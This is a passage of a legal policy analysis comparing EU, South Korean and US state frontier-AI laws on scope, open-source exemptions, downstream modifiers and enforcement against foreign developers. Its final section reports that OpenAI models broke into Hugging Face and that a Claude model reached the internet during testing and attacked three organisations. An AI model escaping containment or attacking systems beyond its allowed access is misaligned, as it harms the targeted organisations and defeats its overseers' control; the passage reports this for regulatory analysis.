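The research exclusion is hard to reconcile with the EU's notification rule. The Commission expects a developer to estimate its training compute before the main run starts, and to give notice then if the model will pass the systemic-risk threshold, even though the whole project is still research and development. The guidelines refer to developers who are training a model "with a view to placing" it on the market, so the duty to notify apparently depends on the laboratory's plans. It would be hard to disprove a laboratory's claim that it had not yet decided whether to release its model in Europe.

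Some internal uses count as placing a model on the market. The last of the Commission's nine examples covers a model used for a company's internal work, if that work is essential to something the company offers to others or affects the rights of people in the EU. If the Hangzhou laboratory ran a chatbot for European customers and used an unreleased model to screen their messages, that model would probably be on the EU market. Using it to help design next year's chatbot probably would not count, although this becomes less certain as laboratories rely more on their own models for design work.

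The legal basis for this example is weak. Making a model available means supplying it, and a laboratory that uses its own model doesn't supply it to anyone. The example comes from recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory introduction. Under that recital, the duties should not apply to a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and don't affect people's rights. The Commission inferred from this exception that the duties do apply to other internal uses. The inference is reasonable, but a laboratory could challenge it in court.

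The Act also applies to providers and deployers of AI systems abroad if the output is used in the EU, even if the underlying model is not on the EU market. For example, it covers a consultancy in Singapore that runs a foreign model on its own computers and emails the resulting reports to a client in Milan. The Act has no matching clause for general-purpose models, so the model's developer has no duties merely because the client uses those reports.

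The Commission plans more guidance on the Act during 2026. Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act* mentions requests for clearer advice on the research exemptions, particularly from people working on pre-clinical research and medical products. Guidance written for them may not help a foreign AI laboratory.

### South Korea's effects test

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers acts abroad that "affect the domestic market or users", according to the clause quoted in the compliance company FairNow's *What is the South Korea AI Basic Act?* The act has no equivalent of the EU's concept of placing on the market. It applies to AI businesses, including developers and companies that build products on other developers' models.

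The clause's wording could cover almost any popular open-weight model. If a hospital in Busan downloads a Chinese model and uses it to answer patients' questions, the upload in China has affected users in South Korea. The courts may read the clause more narrowly. South Korea's competition law has a similar clause, which the Supreme Court limited in a 2014 air cargo cartel case to foreign conduct with direct, significant and reasonably foreseeable effects on the Korean market. If judges read the AI act in the same way, the developer could argue that the effect on patients was indirect because it depended on the hospital's decision, a defence that would not be available to a laboratory that offered a chatbot to Koreans.

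A licence that excludes South Korea, like Tencent's, is harder to assess there than in the EU because the Korean act does not explain how a developer can opt out of the market. The licence would be evidence that the developer did not expect Korean users, but it would carry little weight if the model became popular there anyway.

The act imposes transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety duties for frontier models, and broader duties for high-impact systems, according to Eichen's *A Window Into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. High-impact systems are those used in sensitive areas such as public services and the assessment of schoolchildren. The safety duties are the closest match to the American and European laws. *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes them as a risk management plan, measures to protect users throughout the system's life, and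 a report on the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

The act leaves the compute threshold for these safety duties to a presidential decree, which sets it at 10^26 FLOP, about the same as in the US states and ten times the EU figure. The decree applies the duties only to systems that also use the most advanced technology and pose a broad and serious risk to life, physical safety or basic rights. A developer just above the threshold can therefore dispute whether its system meets the other two conditions, which a developer in California cannot do.

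### Domestic agents and fines

The Korea Legislation Research Institute (2025) uses the term "domestic agent" for the Korean equivalent of an authorised representative. Only some foreign companies need one. According to the news agency Kabar's *S. Korea becomes 1st nation to enact comprehensive law*, a company has to appoint an agent if it meets any one of three tests:

- It has worldwide revenue of at least 1 trillion won a year (about $681 million).
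- It has sales in South Korea of at least 10 billion won.
- It has at least 1 million daily users in the country.

Kabar reports that OpenAI and Google meet the criteria.

Accounts differ on whether the second test counts total sales in South Korea or only revenue from AI services. Cooley describes it as revenue from AI services, which is probably the better reading because South Korea's older agent rule for foreign online companies used the same three numbers and counted revenue from the online service. The difference matters to a company that sells a lot of phones in South Korea but very little AI.

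The revised decree also covers companies that the ministry has fined for ignoring a correction or suspension order, according to Chambers' *Recent Regulatory Trends in AI Industry*. This can include a smaller foreign company, but only after the ministry has found it, issued the order and fined it without an agent's help.

| | EU authorised representative | Korean domestic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who must appoint one | Any provider outside the EU, whatever its size, unless the open-source exemption applies | A foreign company with no Korean office that meets a size test or has been fined for defying an order |
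| Main work | Checking compliance, keeping documents, answering the AI Office | Filing safety results, asking the ministry whether a system is high-impact, helping to carry out the high-impact duties |
| If the developer breaks the law | Must resign and inform the AI Office | No similar duty |

The Korean tests suit companies that sell a service. A laboratory that only publishes weights may have little revenue, and the people using copies of its model are customers of the Korean firms that run them. The laboratory could therefore have a large effect in South Korea without needing an agent. Conversely, a big company may have to appoint an agent who has almost nothing to do, because the company's AI is neither above the compute threshold nor high-impact.

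*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends dropping the revenue and user tests and basing the oversight of foreign firms on whether their systems are high-impact. Revenue is a poor measure of danger, but a local agent is useful mainly because it lets officials reach the company. They are most likely to need to do that when a service has a million Korean users, whatever its risk category.

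FairNow lists three breaches that can lead to a fine: failing to appoint an agent, breaking the transparency rules for generative AI and failing to comply with regulators. The list doesn't include neglecting the safety duties for the largest models. The ministry can fine a developer for that only if the developer disobeys an order to comply.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. A company that meets the 1 trillion won test earns more than 30,000 times the maximum fine every year. The act took effect on 22 January 2026, but the government planned a one-year grace period, so the earliest fines would come in late January 2027.

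## Open-source exemptions and responsibility after release

The EU AI Act excuses open-source developers from some paperwork unless their model presents systemic risk. The California, New York and Illinois laws give open-source developers no special treatment. All four laws leave the main safety duties with the developer that trained the model, and they rarely give any to the people who modify, store or run it.

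### What the EU exemption removes

The exemption removes three of the duties that providers of general-purpose models normally have (Slaughter and May, *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?*).

| Duty under the EU AI Act | Open-source model without systemic risk | Open-source model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | No | Yes |
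| Information for companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Authorised representative, if the provider is outside the EU | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with EU copyright law | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |
| Safety duties (evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity) | No | Yes |

In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) explains that open-source models can help research and innovation, and that developers who publish their weights and describe their models have already been fairly transparent. But weights reveal little about what a developer trained on or whether it respected copyright, so open-source developers still have the two duties about training content.

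The open-source exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, because releasing a model openly does not make it less dangerous. Developers cannot regain the exemption by citing safeguards. Safeguards count towards the duty to reduce the risk, but the Commission does not accept them as a reason to drop a model's systemic-risk classification. This makes particular sense for open weights, since anyone who downloads the model can fine-tune the safeguards away.

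A foreign developer of an exempt model, such as a laboratory in Hangzhou, still needs a copyright policy and a training summary, but it does not have to appoint a representative in the EU to answer for them. If it trains a successor using more than 10^25 FLOP, it will normally need a representative, whatever licence it chooses.

### A release that passes and one that fails

To qualify for an open-source exemption, a developer must use a licence that lets anyone freely obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. The licence can require people to give credit or to share modified versions on the same terms. It cannot limit the model to research, forbid redistribution or make companies with many users apply for another licence.

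The guidelines are less clear about safety terms in licences. In one paragraph the Commission allows no restrictions on use beyond credit and sharing terms, but in another it accepts proportionate limits on uses that would seriously threaten public safety, security or fundamental rights. A licence could probably ban using the model to design weapons, but it could not ban using it to build a competing model.

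The developer must also publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. That information includes the kinds of input and output the model handles, its capabilities and limitations, and what someone needs to build it into a product.

Finally, the developer may not make money from access to the model. Charging for commercial use violates this condition, as does requiring users to buy support or provide personal data for anything except security. The developer may still sell optional extras, including a premium version with more features. A company can therefore give its weights away, sell hosted access to people who would rather not run the model themselves, and still qualify.

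*What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* (2025), a guide published on Hugging Face, gives OLMo 2 as an example of an exempt model and Meta's Llama 3-8B as one that is not. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, released OLMo 2 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits almost any use. The institute also published the training data and code, which the exemption does not require. Anyone can download Llama 3-8B for free, but Meta's licence requires companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when the model was released to ask Meta for separate permission. Both models were trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, so the difference comes from the licence.

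Moonshot's licences show how small that difference can be. Its Kimi K3 licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, so the model fails the Commission's test. Kimi K2 probably passes, because its earlier licence only requires very large commercial products to display the model's name, which is a form of credit.

Developers that earn nothing from their models may not need the exemption. The guide cites the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, whose recitals state that supplying free software without monetising it should not count as commercial activity. If courts read the AI Act the same way, these developers would not be placing their models on the market and would have none of these duties. The comparison is only suggestive, because it relies on the recitals of a different law.

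### What "open" leaves closed

A developer that publishes its weights has opened only part of its system. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, in *Untangling AI Openness* (2026), divide an AI system into eight components:

- compute
- data
- source code
- model weights
- system prompts (standing instructions that the model receives before a user's message)
- operational control and records
- the applications built on the model
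- the people who do the work

A developer can open each of these to a different degree, with different effects on safety, innovation, public control and national security. Nobel and colleagues criticise policymakers for treating a model as simply open or closed, and they include the EU AI Act in this criticism because it focuses on weights.

The criticism is partly fair, because a developer can qualify for the EU exemption without releasing its training data, training code or safety test results. But the Act makes some of the distinctions the critics ask for. Developers of open-source models still have to summarise their training content, because publishing a model's weights doesn't reveal the data it was trained on.

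The EU and the states should pay more attention to who controls how a model runs after release and who holds the records of its use. Control and records both pass to whoever downloads the weights. The developer keeps most of the legal duties but no longer has the information it needs to perform some of them.

### No exemption in the three states

None of the three state laws mentions a model's licence in defining who has duties. The New York State Assembly text has exceptions for academic research at the state's universities and for Empire AI, a research computing consortium, but neither depends on whether a model is open. Small open-source projects avoid these duties only because they fall below the thresholds. For example, the 13-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 took roughly 4 × 10^23 operations to train, about 1/250 of the threshold for a frontier model.

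| Training compute | EU: open-source licence | EU: published weights, restrictive licence | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Copyright policy and training summary | Also documentation, information for other companies and, if abroad, a representative | None |
| 5 × 10^25 | All duties, including safety | All duties, including safety | None |
| 2 × 10^26 | All duties, including safety | All duties, including safety | Transparency and incident reports; much more if group revenue exceeds $500 million |

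An open-source licence therefore reduces a developer's duties only in the EU, and normally only for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Under the US state laws, a non-profit that published a frontier model would have the same light duties as a start-up that sold one. Meta would have the full set of duties even if it released its model under a permissive licence.

### Duties after the weights are public

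Before release, a developer that plans to publish its model's weights can assess the model, write a safety framework and publish a transparency report, just as any other developer can. The states' security rules are also compatible with publishing weights. Under AGORA's copy of California's SB 53, a large frontier developer's framework must describe how it secures "unreleased model weights", and the other two states' laws use the same words. The EU's code of practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show compliance, ends its security commitment for a model once the developer has published the weights.

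After release, the position is more mixed.

| Duty or request | What a publisher of weights can still do |
|---|---|
| Keep its documents and framework up to date | All of it |
| Keep assessing systemic risk (EU) | Test its own copy, including against new fine-tuning methods |
| Report serious incidents | Report the ones it hears about |
| Strengthen safeguards | Release a better version, which nobody has to install |
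| Withdraw the model | Remove its own download page and close its hosted service |

EU law requires developers to assess and reduce a model's systemic risk throughout its lifecycle, which the European Commission takes to include its use. Developers must therefore keep testing after release. If a developer later finds a serious problem, it can warn people and publish a fix, but the old copies will still work.

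The loss of records affects incident reporting most. The states' deadlines start only when the developer discovers a critical safety incident or, in New York and Illinois, learns enough to reasonably believe one has happened. If the model was running on a stranger's computer, the developer may first learn of the incident from the news, or may not learn of it at all. Large frontier developers must still describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. A publisher of weights could identify them by setting up an address for reports and following security research.

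The definition of an incident also fits open weights badly. One kind of critical safety incident is unauthorised access to, or modification of, a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. An open-source licence authorises everyone to obtain and modify the weights. If someone removed the safeguards from a published model and a person died as a result, the developer could argue that the modification was authorised and so did not have to be reported under this heading. The developer would still have to report catastrophic harm, or a loss of control that injured someone. A licence that forbids dangerous uses might make the modification unauthorised, so a developer with stricter terms could have more to report.

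A large frontier developer should also be careful about what it promises in its framework, because the states can fine it for breaking those promises. If it publishes a model's weights, it cannot keep a promise to suspend the model if it proves dangerous. It would do better to promise that its own staff will try to remove the model's safeguards before release.

According to the Illinois General Assembly's text, a large developer must keep its full audit report for as long as a frontier model "is deployed plus 5 years". A hosted model's deployment ends when the developer switches it off, but it is unclear when a published model's deployment ends. If it continues as long as people can get copies, the developer may have to keep the report forever.

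### What California rejected in SB 1047

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a much stricter bill than SB 53, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. It would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training began, the developer would have needed a safety protocol and the ability to carry out a "full shutdown".

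Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this "kill switch" among the bill's most controversial provisions and notes that critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. The objection was strong against early drafts, because a developer cannot shut down copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators later limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer controlled, so the final bill would not have required developers to shut down those copies.

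The treatment of derivatives was a more lasting problem. A derivative could be an exact copy of the model, a lightly fine-tuned copy or a copy combined with other software. The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and the derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties, and could not release a model if that risk was unreasonable. Responsibility passed to a fine-tuner only if the fine-tuner used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million, so the original developer would have remained partly responsible for almost every fine-tuned version on a public repository.

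Nobel and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that open-weight frontier models could not have satisfied the bill, because a developer cannot patch copies or prevent harmful uses after release. The bill required reasonable care rather than a guarantee against harm, and a developer could have tested how easily cheap fine-tuning brought out dangerous abilities. If it did so very easily, the only careful choice might have been to keep the weights private, and the bill would then have worked as a ban on publishing the most dangerous models. Fines of up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation would have given developers good reason to be cautious.

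SB 53 has no shutdown duty, no ban on risky releases and no rules on derivatives. It also drops the yearly audits, which Illinois has since adopted in its own law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the result "a very light-touch approach". An open-weight developer can comply with SB 53 by being honest about its model and following its own framework. But the bill also drops the fine-tuning threshold, so California has no clear rule on when someone who modifies a model becomes responsible for it.

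### The EU's one-third rule

Under the Commission's guidelines, a downstream modifier becomes a provider if it significantly changes a model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. An indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with just over 10^25 FLOP and publishes it. A third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. An insurer now fine-tunes the model on a billion tokens of claims records. If the model has 100 billion active weights, the rule of thumb C ≈ 6 × N × D gives:

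6 × 10^11 × 10^9 = 6 × 10^20 FLOP

That is less than 1/5,000 of the threshold. The insurer would have to train the model on more than 5 trillion tokens to become a provider, which is closer to building a new model than adapting one.

A modifier that crossed the threshold would inherit the systemic-risk classification. It would have to notify the Commission and take on the safety duties, and it could not use the open-source exemption. Its documentation, copyright policy and training summary would have to cover only the modification. This limit makes sense because the modifier may know almost nothing about how the laboratory trained the original.

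If modifiers neither know nor can estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission substitutes a threshold of a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other. The substitute can be much stricter than a third of the model's actual compute. For Kimi K2, trained with an estimated 3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third is about 10^24 FLOP, but the substitute is only 3.3 × 10^22. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

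Who modified the model also matters. A firm that downloads weights and trains them on its own machines is clearly the modifier. If a customer fine-tunes a hosted model through an API, the original developer keeps the weights, and the Commission says control over the weights may be an important factor in identifying the modifier.

The one-third compute indicator works poorly for safety because removing a model's refusals takes very little compute. The underlying test mentions changes in systemic risk, so the Commission could try to treat someone who strips out safeguards as a provider. But the Commission's FAQ says that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and then gives the one-third indicator, which would make such a case harder to argue.

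The original developer probably has to plan for small modifications. The Commission makes developers who make large modifications responsible partly because the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how so much training will affect the model's risks. It does not say this about small modifications, and people have been removing safeguards from published models for years. A developer of an open-weight model with systemic risk should therefore expect the Commission to ask whether it tested for such modifications before release.

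### Does a small fine-tuner inherit the total?

The state laws have no one-third rule. They count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". Lawyers can read this provision in two ways.

Suppose a laboratory trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and publishes it, and a firm then fine-tunes a copy with 10^21. On the broad reading, the firm is a frontier developer because it trained a foundation model whose total includes the original run and therefore exceeds 10^26. The phrase "preceding foundation model" supports this reading because it does not require the same company to have made both models. Davis Polk's summary of the New York law is close to this reading, since it counts later training "applied to a preceding foundation model" and omits the words "the developer".

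The narrow reading counts only the firm's own computing. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. The firm used 10^21 operations, which is 1/100,000 of the threshold. On the broad reading, the quoted words would add almost nothing to the definition.

The narrow reading is better in both states. A firm that fine-tunes a published model does not *use* the computing power that the laboratory used to train it, even if the definition refers back to the counting sentence, which includes the original run. California's legislators also wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, and the broad reading would cover a two-person start-up that briefly fine-tuned a published model.

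The answer is less certain in Illinois. Its definition covers a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications", but omits the words about what that person has used. The firm can still argue that it did not train anything using 10^26 operations. Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes that the legislature largely modelled the act on California's, which is a reason to read the two alike, but a court could also decide that legislators left the words out on purpose.

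In Illinois, the choice between the two readings matters most for large companies outside the AI industry. If the broad reading is right, an insurer with $2 billion in revenue that fine-tunes a published frontier model is a large frontier developer. It would have to register if it used the model in Illinois, and from 2028 it would need a safety framework and a yearly audit. Legislators probably did not intend that, but it would be sensible for an insurer's lawyers to ask the state before relying on the narrow reading.

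The narrow reading has a drawback too. If one laboratory trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and an unrelated company adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model has passed 10^26, but neither company has used that much. Under California and New York law, it would then be a frontier model without a frontier developer. The EU avoids some of this problem by treating who is responsible for a model and how much compute went into it as separate questions. Its guidelines count the compute used to train any existing weights that a provider builds on, but that count does not by itself make someone a provider.

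### Repositories, cloud companies and firms that run the weights

The EU Act's duties for general-purpose models do not apply to a repository that only stores someone else's weights, since the uploader is the provider. The same is normally true of a cloud company that runs another developer's model. The duties could apply to either if it trained its own models or modified one heavily enough.

A European company that builds a product on downloaded weights may be the provider of an AI system, and one that uses such a product is a deployer. Their duties depend mainly on what the product does. The high-risk rules will cover a tool that screens job applicants once they apply, whereas few duties apply to a tool that summarises meetings. Neither company has to assess the underlying model for systemic risk. The company that builds the product can complain to the AI Office if it thinks the model's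 provider has broken the rules, but it has no right to the provider's documentation if the model is exempt as open-source.

In California, Illinois and New York, hosts and deployers have no safety duties unless they are also frontier developers. Davis Wright Tremaine reached this conclusion about New York, and the definitions in the California and Illinois laws support it for those states. The daily penalty for failing to register is loosely worded, but it should not apply to hosts and deployers either.

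SB 1047 would have required cloud companies to identify customers who bought enough computing to train a covered model, and to be able to shut down those customers' machines. The current laws contain nothing similar. They require developers to report critical safety incidents, but a developer may have no logs. A cloud company with alarming logs could send them in, since all three states accept incident reports from the public, but it does not have to.

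South Korea gives more responsibility to local companies that build products on other developers' models. A Korean firm that offers a chatbot based on downloaded Chinese weights must tell users they are dealing with AI, and it has further duties if the chatbot has a high-impact use such as medical advice. These duties apply to the firm's own service and don't require it to repeat the safety tests the Chinese developer should have done.

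### When no reachable party has the safety duties

The rules on developers, modifiers and hosts can combine to leave a regulator with nobody to approach.

| Situation | Who has the safety duties | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A hospital in Buffalo runs a frontier model from a foreign laboratory with no American office | The laboratory | New York may be unable to reach it, and the hospital and host have no duties |
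| A firm in Lyon removes the safeguards from a foreign model with systemic risk, using 10^21 FLOP | The original laboratory, for the model it released | The firm is far below the one-third threshold |
| A firm in Lyon adds 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to an open-source model trained with 8 × 10^24 | Probably nobody | The total passes 10^25, but the firm added less than a third |
| A company in California adds 2 × 10^25 operations to another company's 9 × 10^25 | Nobody, on the narrow reading | Neither company used 10^26 itself |
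| A laboratory publishes a frontier model and then closes down | Nobody | The copies outlast the company |

Regulators could deal with some of these cases without new legislation. The Commission could find that the second firm in Lyon had significantly changed the model's capabilities, since the one-third rule is only an indicator. New York's oversight office could issue a rule on how to count compute when two companies train a model one after the other, though it could not change the definition of a frontier developer.

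The firm that removes safeguards is harder to regulate. A compute threshold low enough to cover it would also cover thousands of companies that fine-tune models for ordinary work, because both use about the same amount of computing. A rule based on what the modification does would be more precise, but someone would have to test the modified models, and many people who remove safeguards upload their versions under pseudonyms.

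In the Buffalo case, the law already assigns the duties to the right company, because the laboratory was best placed to test the model before release. Moving those duties to the hospital would give New York a defendant it could enforce the law against, but the hospital could not produce a risk assessment for a training run it had no part in. At most, the state could require the hospital to use only models whose developers had published a risk assessment.

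## Enforcing a safety law against a developer abroad

Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou releases a frontier model in March 2027. Its corporate group earns $2 billion a year, so it is a large frontier developer under New York's RAISE Act. The laboratory sells API access to New Yorkers and publishes the weights on Hugging Face, but it has no office, staff or bank account in the United States. It has not registered with the state, and its website has neither a safety framework nor a transparency report, so New York's attorney general decides to sue.

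### Finding the breach and getting records

Anyone can spot these breaches. The laboratory's website lacks the documents that developers must post there, and the laboratory is not on the list of registered developers that New York's oversight office must publish. Proving that the law covers the laboratory is harder, because outsiders can only estimate its training compute.

Other breaches leave no public trace. If the laboratory had published a framework and then ignored it, the attorney general would need internal records or a witness to prove it. The New York State Senate text gives officials no power to test a model or inspect a laboratory, and it has no section protecting whistleblowers.

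The attorney general can subpoena businesses, but a company in Hangzhou can ignore a subpoena with little immediate risk. Chinese law forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without official approval. Once a lawsuit has begun, an American judge can order the company to produce documents despite that law, and can draw conclusions against it if it refuses.

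American companies are a better source of evidence. Hugging Face has download records, and a payment processor has records of how many New Yorkers paid for the API and when. These records help to show that the laboratory did business in the state, though they contain no information about how it trained or tested its model.

### Serving papers in China

A lawsuit cannot proceed until the plaintiff formally delivers the court papers to the defendant, which is called service. China and the United States both belong to the Hague Service Convention, a 1965 treaty on serving papers abroad. When the convention applies, it prohibits any method of service it does not mention, according to *E-Service Across Borders*, an article in *Judicature*. The convention allows service by post unless the receiving country objects, and China has objected. In practice, the papers have to go through China's Ministry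 of Justice, according to *Service of extraterritorial judicial documents in mainland China* in *China Business Law Journal*.

Email would be much faster, and some American judges used to allow it in cases against Chinese online sellers. The federal appeals court for New York rejected email service in 2025 in *Smart Study Co., LTD v. Shenzhenshixindajixieyouxiangongsi*, a case that the company behind the song "Baby Shark" brought over counterfeit goods. According to Morrison Foerster's *Second Circuit Holds That the Hague Service Convention Prohibits Email Service*, China's objection to postal service was decisive. The court acknowledged that the official route is slow. In one case it cited, the plaintiff waited two years and spent more than $53,000 before Chinese authorities said they would not serve the state-owned defendants. The ruling does not bind New York's state courts, where the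 attorney general would probably sue, but those courts must still follow the treaty.

China could also argue that a state government's suit for a penalty falls outside the convention, which covers only "civil or commercial" matters. It can refuse a request to serve papers if it thinks compliance would infringe its sovereignty or security, as it did when Missouri sued the Chinese government and several institutions over Covid-19. If the ministry never replies, an American judge can enter judgment after six months, provided the plaintiff has made every reasonable effort to get an answer.

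The attorney general could avoid the convention if the laboratory had an American subsidiary that could accept the papers, or perhaps if the laboratory had agreed to another method. Conflict of Laws' *Changzhou SinoType Technology Co., Ltd., Hague Service Convention and Judgment Enforcement* describes a Chinese company that had agreed in a contract to accept notices by courier. California's Supreme Court held in 2020 that courier delivery was enough. However, Transnational Litigation Blog's *District Court Holds that Serving Chinese Defendants by Email is Prohibited* notes that the US Justice Department thinks parties can agree only to methods the convention authorises.

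New York could use its registration form to get a similar agreement. Registered developers must name three contacts, but the act does not require any of them to be in the United States or to accept court papers. The oversight office decides what information the form requires, so it could ask for an American agent for service. This would help against a developer that registered and later broke the rules, but not against the laboratory in this example.

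The attorney general also has a reason to follow the rules for serving the developer. Global Law Office (2021), a Chinese law firm, warns that China's courts may refuse to recognise a foreign judgment if the plaintiff did not serve the defendant properly.

### Can a New York court hear the case?

The court also needs personal jurisdiction, which is power over the defendant. The US Constitution requires the laboratory to have deliberately dealt with New York, and the lawsuit to relate to those dealings. New York's statute covers companies that do business in the state or supply services there.

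API sales give the attorney general a good case. The laboratory sold New Yorkers the model the lawsuit is about and could see their billing addresses. Its best reply is that it sells to everyone on the same terms and never singled out New York.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that kind of reply in *Brandon Briskin v. Shopify, Inc* (2025). Briskin had bought clothes online while in California, and alleged that Shopify, the Canadian company that processed the payment, had secretly put tracking software on his phone and collected his data. Shopify argued that it had not aimed its conduct at California, because it treated customers there like customers anywhere else. The court held that an online platform aims its conduct at a state if its contacts there are its own choice and not "random, isolated, or fortuitous", even if it serves the whole country.

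Bloomberg Law's *Shopify En Banc Loss Opens Courthouse Doors for E-Commerce Cases* notes that many other federal appeals courts still require conduct aimed at the particular state. *Briskin* therefore helps California's attorney general more than New York's. But it is not hard to sue an online seller in New York. In 2010 the federal appeals court that covers New York let a case go ahead against a California business that had shipped one counterfeit handbag to the state and sold other goods there.

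If the laboratory only published weights, the attorney general could easily lose at this stage. *Briskin* left in place an older rule that requires "something more" than passive publishing, as the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Takes a Wrecking Ball to Internet Personal Jurisdiction Law* notes in an otherwise scathing review. A laboratory that only uploads a file has no customers in New York and may not know who downloads it. The attorney general could point out that Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York City, but the laboratory chose the repository for its worldwide audience. The RAISE Act can therefore apply to a model because it is "operating" in New York, even when no court there can hear a case against its developer.

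### The penalty and how to collect it

| Law | Maximum penalty | Who can be fined | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Large frontier developers | A court, if the attorney general sues |
| New York RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one; $1,000 a day for not registering | Large frontier developers | A court, if the attorney general sues; the oversight office for the daily penalty |
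| Illinois SB 315 | The same as New York | Large frontier developers | A court, if the attorney general sues; the emergency management agency for the daily penalty |
| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Any provider of a general-purpose model | The European Commission, subject to review by the Court of Justice |

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the 2026 amendment cut New York's penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

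The laboratory has failed to publish two documents. The act does not make clear whether the second failure counts as a later violation. If the court decides that it does, the maximum penalty is $4 million. A year without registering adds $365,000, plus the laboratory's unpaid share of the regulator's costs. The total is about 0.2% of the group's annual revenue. In the EU, a fine of 3% of the same revenue would be $60 million.

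If the laboratory does not respond to the lawsuit, the attorney general can ask for a default judgment. The easiest money to collect is then whatever American companies owe the laboratory. A New York court can order an app store, payment processor or cloud reseller within its jurisdiction to hand over money it was going to send to Hangzhou. This works only until the laboratory changes its payment arrangements. The attorney general cannot reach the laboratory's accounts in China by serving an order on a Chinese bank's Manhattan branch, because New York's highest court confirmed in 2014 that such an order does not freeze accounts at branches abroad.

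A court in Hangzhou will not collect a RAISE Act penalty either, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. Chief Justice John Marshall stated the principle in 1825: "The courts of no country execute the penal laws of another." Courts distinguish penalties, which punish wrongs against the public and usually go to the government, from compensation for a private person's loss. Chinese courts have enforced some American commercial judgments since 2017, but a RAISE Act penalty is plainly a punishment rather than compensation.

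The principle exists mainly because a penalty is an exercise of government power. A court that collected one for a foreign government would be carrying out that government's policy in its own country. If it helped some governments and not others, it would also have to decide whose policies deserved support. The US Supreme Court applied the principle even between American states in *Wisconsin v. Pelican Insurance* (1888), when Wisconsin tried to collect penalties from a Louisiana insurer that had not filed its annual returns. Later decisions have weakened the principle between states but not between countries. New York's law on recognising foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, so its courts would be no more likely to enforce a European fine than a court in Hangzhou would be to enforce a New York one.

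An uncollected judgment could still be enforced if the laboratory later expanded into the United States, but it may not matter to a company with no such plans. Missouri won a default judgment of about $24 billion in its Covid-19 case in March 2025, and then had to look for Chinese-owned property in the United States to seize.

### What the European Commission can do

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models without suing them. However, the Commission's document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes informal technical dialogues with developers as its "first tool of choice".

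If dialogue fails, the Commission can demand documents and access to the model. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), that access can cover the source code, the weights, the servers that run the model and everything the developer's own employees can see. The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity. Since the Commission can already download the weights of an open-weight model, it would more likely need the records of pre-release safety tests and access to the hosted version, which may have different safeguards.

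The European Commission's *Article 93* lets the Commission "request" that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that ignores such a request. It can also fine a developer for withholding information or access, which is much easier to prove than the breach the developer may be trying to hide.

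When a risk of serious harm makes a case urgent and the Commission finds an apparent breach, it can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. In an ordinary case it must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each step in the investigation restarts that period, normally up to a limit of ten years. Once the decision is final, national authorities have another five years to collect the fine, and each attempt restarts that period. A foreign developer that returns to Europe years later could therefore still have to pay an old fine.

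The AI Office may not have enough people to handle many large cases. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

The European Commission's most prominent inquiries so far concern two American companies. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic said that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The Commission sent both companies requests for information in October. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating them. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*,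 reports that on 6 December the Commission had still "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Formal proceedings had not begun, but could open in December or January, according to Bloomberg's sources. Lawyers doubt whether the Act covers the incidents, because they happened during testing and the Act has exemptions for research.

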